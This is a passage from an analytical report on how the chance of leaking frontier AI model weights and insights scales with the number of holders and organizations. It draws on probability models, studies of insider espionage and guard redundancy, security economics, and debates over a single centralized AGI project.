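When uncertainty about the leak rate applies to every holder at once, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the risk. Suppose a laboratory thinks its vetting and monitoring are equally likely to be good, making every holder's rate 0.00001, or poor, making every holder's rate 0.001. With 1,000 holders, the risk of a leak is 1% in the first case and 63% in the second, so the overall risk is the average of the two, 32%. Using the average rate of 0.000505 would give 40%.

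| Holders | Chance of a leak using the average rate | Chance of a leak averaging over the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 55% |

The expected number of leaks is the same in both columns. Under shared uncertainty, though, the leaks are concentrated in the case where security is poor, and many of them are second or third leaks, which don't raise the chance of at least one. With 10,000 holders, whether a leak occurs depends mostly on whether the laboratory's security is good, which is a roughly even chance, and adding more people changes the probability of a leak only slowly. The lower figure is not a safety gain, because a leak is almost certain if security is poor.

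If the laboratory with 1,000 holders gets through a year without a leak, the probability of the poor-security case falls from 50% to 27%, and the laboratory's estimate of next year's risk falls from 32% to 18%, although nobody has behaved differently. This gives some support to Ross's view that past secrecy predicts future secrecy. But the update is valid only if the laboratory would have noticed a leak, and an intelligence service that copies the weights would try to avoid detection.

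Holders can also fail together, as when a flaw in the server software exposes the weights. If such a common-cause failure has a 2% chance each year and each holder independently has a 0.001% chance of leaking them, the total annual risk is 2.0% with 20 holders and 3.0% with 1,000. Fifty times as many holders raise the risk by only about half, because most of it comes from the common-cause failure, which doesn't depend on the number of holders.

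Deliberate disclosure for reasons of principle is harder to fit into the model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step alone. If each acts on private judgment, the step will be taken more often than it should be. Publishing a model's weights could be such a step. If holders' mistakes of judgment are independent, the familiar formula applies, with p as the chance that one person wrongly decides to publish. But holders read the same news and hear the same internal arguments, so a company scandal might raise p for all of them at once.

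All these calculations hold p fixed as n grows. The Noisy Channel doubts this assumption, arguing that people in larger companies have less of a stake in the company's success and that strict hiring is hard to sustain. Quist also made an exception to the linear relationship for overheard conversations between colleagues, which depend on the number of pairs of people who might talk.

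## Reasons risk could grow faster than the number of people

Under the independent-holder formula, risk grows at most linearly with the number of people. It could grow faster if leaks depend on contact between people, because the number of possible contacts grows faster than the number of people. It could also grow faster if each person poses more risk as their organization grows.

### Leaks that happen between pairs

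If a secret can slip out when two people who know it talk, and every pair is equally likely to let it slip, the risk grows roughly with the square of the number of people who know it. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. *Models for Managing Secrets* (Steele, 1989) describes several simple probability models of secrecy, in one of which the risk grows this way.

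Quist applied the same idea to US government secrets. Two colleagues who both know a secret might talk in an insecure place, such as a cafeteria, carpool or airport, and accidentally say something classified that a stranger overhears. To estimate the number of such conversations, Quist multiplied the number of pairs by an "interaction constant", which is how often a pair talks in places like these. Above about 50 people, having ten times as many people makes this risk roughly a hundred times greater. The risks from the other routes in Quist's model, including spying and careless letters, grow in proportion to the number of people, so overheard talk could become the main route in a large enough project.

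The project size at which overheard talk becomes a bigger risk than spying depends on who is listening. Quist guessed that one such conversation in 100 contains a slip, and that in public places a stranger overhears between one slip in 100 and one in ten. Suppose that each pair has one such conversation a year, that strangers overhear one slip in 100, and that one cleared person in 100,000 becomes a spy each year. If one eavesdropper in 100,000 would pass the secret to a foreign government, overheard talk is the bigger risk only above about 20,000 people. That threshold falls to about 20 people if one eavesdropper in 100 would pass it on because foreign agents frequent the bars where the staff drink.

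Quist also worked out what happens when 1,000 people who know a secret work in groups that never meet.

| Arrangement of 1,000 people | Possible pairs |
|---|---|
| One group | 499,500 |
| Ten isolated groups of 100 | 49,500 |
| A hundred isolated groups of ten | 4,500 |
| Everyone isolated | 0 |

Dividing 1,000 people into ten isolated groups of 100 cuts the number of pairs about tenfold, even though everyone still knows the secret. (The Manhattan Project also kept its groups apart, but mainly to limit how much any one spy could learn.) If a project expands by adding more such groups, each one adds 4,950 pairs, so the total grows only in proportion to the number of people.

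### How many colleagues people actually talk to

Quist doubted that the square law holds for large projects, because nobody talks to thousands of colleagues. Each person may know most of the others in a project of 100 people, but probably deals with a few hundred at most in a project of 10,000. Quist therefore suggested capping the number of people in the pair formula at about 100, however many know the secret.

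Taken literally, this cap is too strict, because it implies that 10,000 people have no more risky conversations than 100 do. A more natural version limits each person to 99 colleagues and lets the number of people keep growing.

| People who know the secret | All possible pairs | Pairs if each person talks to at most 99 others | Pairs if the formula stops at 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
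| 100 | 4,950 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 495,000 | 4,950 |

If each person has a limited number of contacts, the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size up to 100 people and linearly after that. Quist makes a similar point in a footnote, suggesting that 1,000 people might behave like a fully connected group of 300 or fewer, which would have at most 44,850 pairs.

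Phone and email records also show contacts growing much more slowly than the square law predicts. If everyone in a city called everyone else, doubling the population would double the contacts per person. *The scaling of human interactions with city size* (2012) found that the total number of phone contacts in Portuguese cities grows as the population to the power of about 1.12. The paper says this means 12% more contacts per person with each doubling, but an exponent of 1.12 gives about 9%. In Brazil, *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data* (2025) estimated about ten contacts per person in São Paulo and seven in Belém, which has roughly an eighth of the population.

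Email at a research institution more closely resembles communication at an AI laboratory. *Graph Evolution* counted pairs of people who had written to each other within a moving window of about two months, and found that the number of pairs grew as the number of users raised to the power of 1.21. Part of that increase came from people using email more over time, so the effect of having more users alone is probably smaller.

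With exponents of 1.12 to 1.21, ten times as many people have 13 to 16 times as many links, compared with the 100 times that the square law predicts. Risk could grow faster than the number of links if secrets slip out mainly in group discussions. *Clique Densification in Networks* (Pi, Burghardt and colleagues, 2023) found that, in networks that included email, the number of groups whose members are all linked to one another grew faster than the number of people, and the number of larger groups grew faster still. However, none of these studies counted careless remarks, and people who work on secret projects may talk less freely than people phoning their friends.

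### Whether the pair argument applies to weights

The pair argument fits algorithmic insights better than weights, because nobody can accidentally reveal a terabyte file in conversation. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems more capable or efficient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some of the most valuable insights are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

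They list 44 methods of stealing insights. They started with the methods for stealing weights and added six, mainly because people can communicate insights. The six include drawing employees into revealing conversations and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Watching and listening usually help someone steal weights only as one step in a much more complicated operation. The experts they consulted ranked the use of human sources as the most serious kind of threat to insights, but did not estimate how the danger grows with the number of people.

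A conversation could still help someone steal weights by revealing a password, the name of the administrator on duty or the server that holds a spare copy. The eavesdropper would then have to reach that server and get past any other checks, so each careless conversation is much less likely to lead to stolen weights than to reveal a short idea.

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak directly in a given year, and each pair of people who talk to each other adds a one-in-a-million chance. If 10,000 people had access and all of them talked to one another, conversations would cause about 50 expected leaks a year, and individuals would directly cause another 10. If each person talked to at most 99 others, conversations would cause at most about 0.5 expected leaks a year. That would raise the total by only about 5%, and the risk would grow almost in proportion to the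 number of people.

A laboratory may need different limits on access to its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that an organization might reasonably protect its weights at a higher security level than its insights. Insights are harder to confine because many engineers need to know a technique to use it.

Steele also found disinformation a promising way to make secrets last longer. It would probably work less well for weights, because a thief can test a file of weights by running it, whereas a rumor about a training method is hard to check.

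Risk can also grow faster than the number of holders when a laboratory requires two people to approve each copy. If any two holders can approve a copy together, the risk depends on the chance that at least two of them fail, which at first grows roughly with the square of the number of holders. For the 40 holders considered earlier, each with a 0.1% annual chance of failing, the rule cuts the annual risk about fiftyfold, to 0.08%. For 400 such holders, the rule cuts the risk only about fivefold, from 33% to 6.1%, which is about eighty times the risk for 40 holders under the same rule. A laboratory can avoid much of this increase by letting only a few named people give the second approval, because the number of pairs who can approve a copy then grows in proportion to the number of holders.

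### Why each holder might become riskier

Even if people never leak secrets in conversation, risk can grow faster than the number of holders if the leak rate per holder rises as that number grows. For risk to grow with the square of the number of holders, the rate would have to rise tenfold whenever the number of holders grows tenfold.

Besides weaker loyalty and looser hiring, The Noisy Channel raises the possibility that employees who learn a secret through rumor feel less responsible for keeping it than those whom managers entrusted with it. Officially telling fewer people could therefore make some of those left out less careful. This matters more for insights than for weights, because hearing a rumor doesn't give anyone a copy of the weights.

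Leakers can also be harder to catch when more people have access. Quist cites a 1988 account of how the US Justice Department handled requests to investigate leaks. The department often began by asking how many people had had access. If the answer was several hundred, it would probably not investigate, because there were too many people to examine thoroughly. Someone in a large group might therefore reasonably expect to get away with a leak. Good access logs should weaken this effect for model weights, since copying a huge file leaves more traces than talking to a reporter.

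Adding people whose job is to prevent theft can also backfire. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, published in 2004 after the September 11 attacks had led to calls for more of them. Sagan described three ways in which extra guards could reduce security:

- **Common-mode error:** One fault defeats all the safeguards at once. A guard who secretly works for the attackers may be such a fault, and each recruit is another chance of hiring one.
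- **Social shirking:** People make less effort when they expect others to do the job.
- **Overcompensation:** Managers who feel safer take on more dangerous work.

All three could occur at an AI laboratory. A new security engineer with administrator rights guards the weights but also has access to them. Reviewers may read a code change less carefully if they know that four others will read it, and managers may approve more access requests after hiring a monitoring team. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft as a likely case of shirking. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, but apparently none noticed that some switches were upside down. Norman adds that dedicated workers get around security measures that slow them down, for example by propping open locked doors. Similarly, a researcher might make an unapproved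 copy of the weights to meet a deadline.

Guards can themselves become a threat. In 1984, officials posted extra security staff at the residence of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, after a series of death threats. That October, two guards killed her, one a trusted veteran and the other a recent addition, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014). The guide also cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. That figure is a good reason to count guards among the people with access, but it doesn't show whether guards in large forces steal more often than guards in small ones.

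The danger from infiltrators grows in proportion to the number of recruits if every recruit carries the same risk. It grows faster only if recruits become riskier as their number rises. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated one way this could happen. In a conference version, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers can properly supervise ten guards and that infiltration becomes easier as the force grows beyond that number.

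| Guards | Chance that each is an infiltrator | Expected infiltrators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.005 |
| 12 | 1% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.3 |

Doubling the force multiplies the expected number of infiltrators by sixty. In the simulation, security improved at first but declined before reaching its target, which prompted more hiring. Shirking alone wasted effort but did not cause a decline. These results follow from assumed numbers, so they show that a modest failure of supervision could produce very steep growth, but not that it usually does.

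### Whether larger organizations can be safer

Larger laboratories also have advantages. A monitoring system or vetting department costs about the same for 150 people with access as for 100, so a larger laboratory can spend more on security in total while spending less per person. A small one may not have enough staff for some safeguards. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, points out that a larger guard force can ensure that two people are always present for critical tasks. A laboratory with only three administrators would struggle to do this at night and during holidays.

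Bunn also argues that a single traitor matters less in a larger force. If three attackers face five guards, one traitor among the guards could decide the fight, but one among twenty probably could not. This advantage does not apply to model weights, because a thief who can copy the file without help does not need to overpower anyone. The other 19 people help only if they can block the copy or notice it in time.

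Bunn gives some evidence that rapid hiring weakens security. After September 11, regulators ordered tighter security at US nuclear power plants. Interviews with guards and other sources suggested that some plants then overworked their existing guards, lowered their hiring standards and held down pay. Background checks also became less thorough, which made it easier for an attacker to get hired. But this evidence, like Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, concerns organizations that grew faster than their ability to vet and supervise people. A laboratory that has doubled its staff in a year may have a higher leak rate per person with access than one that has been that large for a decade.

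Bunn knew of no public data on the strength of any of these effects, and showed how much the result depends on the assumptions. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn assumed instead that each additional guard cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, which makes a force of six about 91% effective.

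Without better public data on AI laboratories, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the leak rate per holder stays constant as the number of holders grows, and to assume a higher rate where a laboratory has hired people faster than it could vet them. A laboratory that expects its size to make it safer can calculate how far the rate would have to fall. If it grows from 100 holders to 1,000, the rate per holder has to fall by 90% just to keep the expected number of leaks the same.

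## Several organizations and the effect of the least secure one

When several organizations each hold a full copy of the weights, a leak at any one of them exposes the model for all. Suppose k organizations hold copies, and their yearly chances of a leak are q1, q2 and so on up to qk. If the organizations are independent, the formula for individual holders extends to them, with each organization's own risk in place of p, and the chance of at least one leak is

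1 − (1 − q1)(1 − q2)...(1 − qk)

Each q covers every way the weights could leak from one organization. For the hypothetical laboratory with 330 effective holders and a per-holder rate of 0.1%, q would be 28%.

If ten organizations each have a 1% risk of leaking the weights, the combined risk is 9.6%. If one of the ten has a risk of 20% instead, the combined risk rises to 26.9%. Halving the risk at the other nine would lower that only to 23.5%, while halving it at the least secure one would lower it to 17.8%. The combined risk can never be lower than that of the least secure organization.

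### Attackers who choose their target

The formula fits cases where each organization faces its own threats. But a spy agency with the resources for only one serious operation has to choose a target, and the chance of a leak then depends on how well it chooses. In the table, 1% and 20% are the chances that a single operation against an organization succeeds.

| Attacker's approach | All ten organizations at 1% | Nine at 1%, one at 20% |
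|---|---|---|
| One operation, target picked at random | 1% | 2.9% |
| One operation against the least secure | 1% | 20% |
| One operation against each | 9.6% | 26.9% |

If an attacker picks a target at random, the risk is the average across all the organizations, so adding another careful one slightly lowers it. If the attacker finds the least secure organization, the risk is 20% whether there are nine careful organizations or ninety-nine. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases. They can learn a good deal about a target before attacking it, and they can try another if they fail.

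Breaches can also start with a contractor. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got uranium-enrichment secrets through a job at a subcontractor. In April 2026, members of a private online forum reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor, and that Anthropic saw no sign of any effect on its own systems. Although the intruders did not get the model's weights, they were able to use the model without having to defeat Anthropic's own defenses.

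### Adding organizations of unknown quality

The people running a program that admits new organizations may know little about how secure each one is. Suppose each new member's yearly risk of a leak is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20%. The expected risk of the least secure of k members is then 20% × k/(k + 1). This is because k random points divide the range into k + 1 gaps of equal average size, and the highest point lies one gap below the top.

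The last column of the table assumes a different population of organizations, in which 19 in 20 have a 1% risk and 1 in 20 has a 50% risk.

| Organizations | Expected worst, risks spread over 0–20% | Chance of at least one leak, same spread | Expected worst, one in 20 at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 19% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 15% | 27% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 41% | 12.1% |
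| 10 | 18.2% | 65% | 20.7% |
| 30 | 19.4% | 96% | 39.5% |

With risks spread evenly, adding a second organization raises the expected risk at the least secure one by 3.3 percentage points, while adding an eleventh raises it by only 0.15. A government worried only about attackers who find the weakest target might therefore see little difference between three organizations and thirty, but the chance that at least one of them leaks rises from 27% to 96%.

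The early levelling-off also depends on bad organizations being common enough that the first few members probably include one. If bad organizations are rare but very bad, as in the last column, increasing the number of members from three to thirty makes the expected worst member about five times as bad.

A government that can judge security would presumably admit the most secure organizations first, which changes the curve again. Suppose it ranks thirty candidates whose risks rise in equal steps to 20%. The worst of the top three has a risk of 2% and the worst of the top ten 6.7%, so the weakest member's risk rises steadily instead of levelling off. The combined risk grows faster than the number of members, from 4% with three to 31% with ten, because each new member is less secure than all the earlier ones. Good selection makes a small program much safer, but it also makes expansion riskier.

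### Why each organization may spend too little

These calculations treat each organization's risk as given. In practice, organizations decide how much to spend on security, and what one of them does affects how much the others' spending reduces the risk. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways in which people's efforts can combine, using the example of a wall that defends a city. Under "total effort", safety depends on the sum of everyone's work. Under "weakest link", it depends on the wall's lowest point. Under "best shot", there are several walls and only the highest matters. Organizations that hold copies of the same weights come close to the weakest-link case if attackers can find the least secure one.

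In Varian's model, organization i gains a value vi if the system holds and pays ci for each unit of effort xi. With n organizations in the weakest-link case, it chooses its effort to maximize

vi × P(lowest of x1, ..., xn) − ci × xi

where P is the probability that the system holds, which rises with the lowest effort. Any effort above the lowest costs money and achieves nothing. If three organizations with equal costs would, left to themselves, spend $10 million, $6 million and $2 million, none has a reason to spend more than $2 million. The organization with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all of them. For model weights this could easily be a host or a contractor, since a leak might cost the developer its most valuable asset but cost the contractor one client.

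They may not even reach $2 million. If everyone expects everyone else to spend $500,000, nobody gains by spending more. According to Varian, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that weakest-link groups can settle at any of a range of equal contributions, down to zero. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports laboratory experiments that strongly confirmed the theory when participants moved in turn. When participants chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the ideal. In Varian's model, moving in turn also leads to the best of the possible outcomes, so organizations that share weights have a reason to let each other see what they spend on security.

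In this theory, the number of organizations matters less than the differences between them. Varian finds that if all the organizations are identical and settle on the best available outcome, they choose the level of effort that is best for the group, whatever its size. If their security costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include an organization for which security is very expensive, so reliability falls as the group grows.

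In the weakest-link model, one organization's extra effort is wasted unless the others match it. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study a less extreme case, in which each organization's precautions do some good but cannot protect it from the others' lapses. Their main example is airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it.

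In their numerical example, an airline that doesn't screen baggage has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. Losing a plane costs an airline 1,000, and screening costs 185. The numbers are unrealistically high, but they make the incentives easy to see.

| One airline's choice | Expected cost if the other screens | Expected cost if the other does not |
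|---|---|---|
| Screen | 185 | 285 |
| Don't screen | 200 | 280 |

Each airline should screen if the other does, and not otherwise. Two outcomes are therefore stable: both airlines screen and pay 185 each, or neither screens and they pay 280 each. They may get stuck in the worse outcome simply because neither trusts the other to screen.

Leaked weights are more like a virus that can spread to every computer on a network than a bomb that can destroy only one plane, because one leak harms everyone who depended on the model staying secret. In Kunreuther and Heal's network version, with the same probabilities and loss, a member that expects nobody else to protect itself would pay at most 180 for protection if it had one partner, 77 if it had nine, and 9 if it had twenty-nine. Its own precautions help only if no partner causes the loss anyway, which becomes less likely with each unprotected partner.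 This is a reason to expect q itself to rise as a program expands, unless members have grounds to trust one another.

Competition could also lead a laboratory to underinvest in security, even if it were the only one with a copy of the weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who guessed that the company's leaders expect little punishment for bad security, but expect to lose the race to build advanced AI if they slow down to improve it. The researcher had no direct knowledge of the leaders' thinking.

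### What a common standard or liability changes

A small penalty can move a group out of the bad outcome. In the two-airline example, a fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening would make screening the cheaper choice whatever the other airline did. Each airline's expected cost would fall from 280 to 185, and neither would pay the fine. In the ten-member network version, the fine would have to exceed about 108, because each member has less to gain from acting alone.

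A compulsory minimum standard solves the same problem by assuring each member that the others will also invest in security. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could enforce one by letting members refuse bags from airlines that don't comply. An AI developer can similarly refuse to give a host a copy of the weights. In an article on homeland security, Brookings recommends combining regulation with insurance and third-party inspections, because a standard that nobody checks gives members little reason to trust one another. AI companies have not yet adopted a common minimum. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

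Liability could in principle serve the same purpose by making an organization pay for the harm its leak does to others. But it may be hard to prove which organization leaked the weights. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bomb, and if ten organizations hold identical files, a stolen copy may give no clue to where it came from. Varian also points out that, in the weakest-link case, an organization that is fully compensated for every failure has less reason to protect itself, even though the group needs effort from all its members. His solution is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and only those who fall short of it pay, so liability needs a standard too.

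A security standard reduces the risk from the least secure member more than it reduces the risk from having many members. Suppose a program rejects every organization whose yearly risk of a leak is above 5%, leaving members whose risks are spread evenly between 0 and 5%.

| Organizations | Expected worst with the 5% limit | Chance of at least one leak with the limit | Chance of at least one leak without it |
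|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8% | 7.3% | 27% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 22% | 65% |
| 30 | 4.8% | 53% | 96% |

Ten organizations that meet the standard are safer than three that nobody has checked. But thirty that meet it still have a combined chance of a leak of more than 50% each year, so a program that expands that far needs a stricter standard that applies to every organization.

### Shared clouds, suppliers and software

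Organizations that look separate may depend on the same cloud company or the same software. In early 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials and was in place for only a few hours, but Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, said it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

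Another gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code. Nobody reported the theft of any weights, but four terabytes would hold two copies of Kimi K3. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Nolan compares the attack to one in 2023, when criminals used a single flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to breach hundreds of organizations.

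Common-cause failures of this kind make the independent formula wrong, though not always in the direction one might expect. Suppose ten organizations each have a yearly risk of about 2%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 18.3%. Now suppose that half of each organization's risk comes from a cloud company that all ten use, and whose failure would expose every copy. If s is the shared risk and r is each organization's own risk, the combined risk is

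1 − (1 − s)(1 − r)^k

With s and r both at 1% and k at 10, this gives 10.5%. The ten organizations pose about as much risk as five or six independent ones, because some failures that would have happened separately now happen together.

Sharing a supplier can lower the risk because each extra copy of the weights is another one that could leak. If ten organizations each use a different cloud company, and each company has a 1% risk of a breach, the combined risk from their clouds is 9.6%. If all ten use the same company, that risk is 1%. The shared company would have to be almost ten times as likely to be breached before sharing became the riskier choice.

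A supplier shared by several organizations might be more likely to be attacked, because breaking into it would be worth far more to an attacker. Sharing a supplier is also more dangerous if the organizations hold different models, since one failure could expose all of them. A laboratory that estimates each partner's risk from that partner's own security may leave out the supplier's risk, which must then be added to the total. Before admitting an organization, a program should ask which new suppliers it would bring. An organization adds mainly its own risk if it uses the existing cloud, but it also adds the cloud company's risk if it brings its own.

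### One large project or several

The dispute over how many organizations should hold the most capable models is sharpest in proposals to merge the leading Western laboratories into one project. That project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that a US commission on relations with China called in 2024 for a program like the Manhattan Project.

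In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that no private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, and that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". In his account, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting and constant monitoring. Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists, also want investment concentrated in a single project. They argue that investors will pay for better AI but not for enough security, so the government should fund the security. Yet most of the energy, defense and national security specialists they spoke to doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day.

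In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note, Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. But it might also provoke stronger and earlier attacks, before its defenses were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. They conclude that stealing the weights would be harder but also more tempting, and that it is unclear which effect would matter more.

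As a rough example with invented figures, suppose three laboratories have 300 effective holders each, all with access to equally valuable weights. Each holder has a yearly leak rate of 0.005%, and each laboratory has a further 3% risk that does not depend on its staff numbers.

| Arrangement | Effective holders | Chance of at least one leak a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories | 900 | 12.7% |
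| One project, same staff | 900 | 7.3% |
| One project, larger staff | 2,000 | 12.2% |
| Larger staff, and stronger attacks that double every rate | 2,000 | 23.0% |
| The same, with government protection that cuts every rate by three-quarters | 2,000 | 6.3% |

Merging removes two of the three organizational risks, but a staff of 2,000 adds back nearly as much risk. The net effect also depends on how much harder attackers try and how much the government's protection helps, and nobody has measured either.

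Forethought sees no reason in principle why the US government could not protect several projects without merging them, or require them to protect themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. If three laboratories received the same protection as the single project in the last row, and attacks on them did not intensify, their combined risk would fall to 3.3%. The security case for merging is therefore strongest if the government can protect one site well but not three.

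The calculation also assumes that a leak from any of the three laboratories would do equal harm. This is true when they hold copies of the same model. Separate laboratories usually hold different models, so a thief who breaks into the least secure one gets only what that laboratory has built. If its best model is a year behind the others, the leak may do much less harm. A merger could remove this protection by giving staff from the least careful laboratory access to the most capable model.

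The security benefit of a merger also depends on the likely attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no project could plausibly keep its weights safe from a superpower, and proposes defending against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders instead. Forethought similarly expects a merger to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal the weights. Stopping weaker thieves would still be useful, but it is a weaker argument for merging than Aschenbrenner's, which rests mainly on Chinese espionage.

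An international project would have some of the same difficulties as having many organizations. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) says that a monopoly would probably make the weights easier to secure, but that involving more countries could make this harder. It proposes encrypting the weights, if this is technically feasible, and giving each founding country one part. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

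The proposal suggests nine founders, and a thief would need the cooperation or the secrets of six. If each founder had an independent 10% chance of failing in either way in a given year, the chance that six or more would fail would be about 1 in 16,000. If each held a full copy instead, the chance of at least one leak would be 61%. However, the encryption protects the weights only in storage, because a data center has to decrypt them to run the model. The proposal spreads data centers across the founding countries, so the security of each site would still matter.

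## Records of spies and thieves among trusted staff

All of these models need a value for the per-holder rate, and the best-documented part of it is the rate at which trusted people become spies. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, the source of Quist's estimate of 1 in 100,000, also mentions that the US Defense Department had 93 detected spies on record for about 1978 to 1988. It gives no headcount to set against them. GAO (1987), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the department's own estimate. About 4.1 million military, civilian and defense-industry staff had security clearances at the start of fiscal year 1985. If that number held for the whole decade, it adds up to 41 million person-years, and

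93 cases ÷ 41 million person-years = 2.3 cases per million cleared people per year

That is about 1 in 440,000 a year, less than a quarter of Quist's figure if Quist meant an annual rate. The two figures are closer if Quist meant the chance that someone spies at any time while holding a clearance. If people kept their clearances for five years on average, about 8.2 million newcomers would have joined the original 4.1 million over the decade, and 93 cases among 12.3 million people is 1 in 132,000. On that reading, 1,000 people who know a secret pose a risk of about 0.2% a year rather than 1%, before any correction for undetected spies.

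A longer record comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses, and groups them by when they began. Only 138 are known to have held a clearance at that point. The table excludes the others, who include spouses of cleared people and agents who passed on unclassified information. It also excludes everyone who began before 1980, because the headcounts start in the 1980s.

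| Cases | Arithmetic | Cases per million cleared people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department records, about 1978–88 | 93 ÷ (10 years × 4.1 million) | 2.3 |
| Herbig, cleared and began in 1980–89 | 50 ÷ (10 years × 4 million) | 1.3 |
| Herbig, cleared and began in 1990–2015 | 37 ÷ (26 years × 4 million) | 0.36 |

Herbig worked mainly from open sources, which may explain why the figure in the first row is higher than the one in the second. The Defense Department's list may also include people without clearances.

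The figure of 4 million is a rough average. GAO (1985) counted about 4.3 million cleared people in March 1985, excluding the National Security Agency and the CIA, while GAO's *Information and Personnel Security* gives 3.7 million for the end of that year and 3.2 million for the end of 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), a research group, the total was 5.1 million in 2013 and just over 4 million in 2016. Modern records are not necessarily better than old ones. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 63% of the 305 clearance statistics it checked at seven agencies were inaccurate or incomplete. Still, the highest headcount is only about 1.6 times the lowest, so this uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty about how many spies were never caught.

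The rate fell by a factor of about three and a half between the 1980s and the later period, although the number of cleared people was broadly similar. Demand for the secrets and the kind of people who held them seem to have mattered more than their number. The Soviet Union and its allies had received about two-thirds of the secrets that Americans passed or tried to pass in the 1980s, and then the Soviet Union collapsed. The 1980s had also brought a wave of young enlisted men who volunteered as spies, usually without success.

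The number of people with access also matters. The government cut about 500,000 clearances between 1985 and 1987. At the Defense Department's rate, that would prevent about one detectable case of spying a year if the people who lost their clearances were typical. They probably weren't, since the easiest clearances to cut belong to people who never needed them.

### What the counts leave out

These rates include only spies whom the authorities identified. Herbig has no doubt that there were others, and later discoveries have confirmed it. The center's database grew from 173 people in 2008 to 209 in 2015, and some of the 36 additions had begun spying decades earlier. The true rate is three times the recorded one if investigators catch one spy in three, and ten times if they catch one in ten.

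| Share of spies caught | Defense Department, 1978–88 | Herbig, 1980–89 | Herbig, 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 per million per year | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| One in three | 6.8 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| One in ten | 23 | 13 | 3.6 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. For an organization with 1,000 holders, these rates give an annual risk of between 0.04% and 2.2% under the independent-holder formula.

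Spies who stay hidden for a long time also distort the recent figures. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years before the FBI arrested them in 2009. Of the spies who began before 1980, 37% spied for at least five years. The share fell to 26% for those who began in the 1980s and 18% for those who began after 1990, which Herbig calls heartening. But part of the fall may be due to the data ending in 2015. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then, and anyone still hidden is missing from the data. For the same reason, the rate of 0.36 per million is probably too low, even if it is meant to cover only spies who will eventually be caught.

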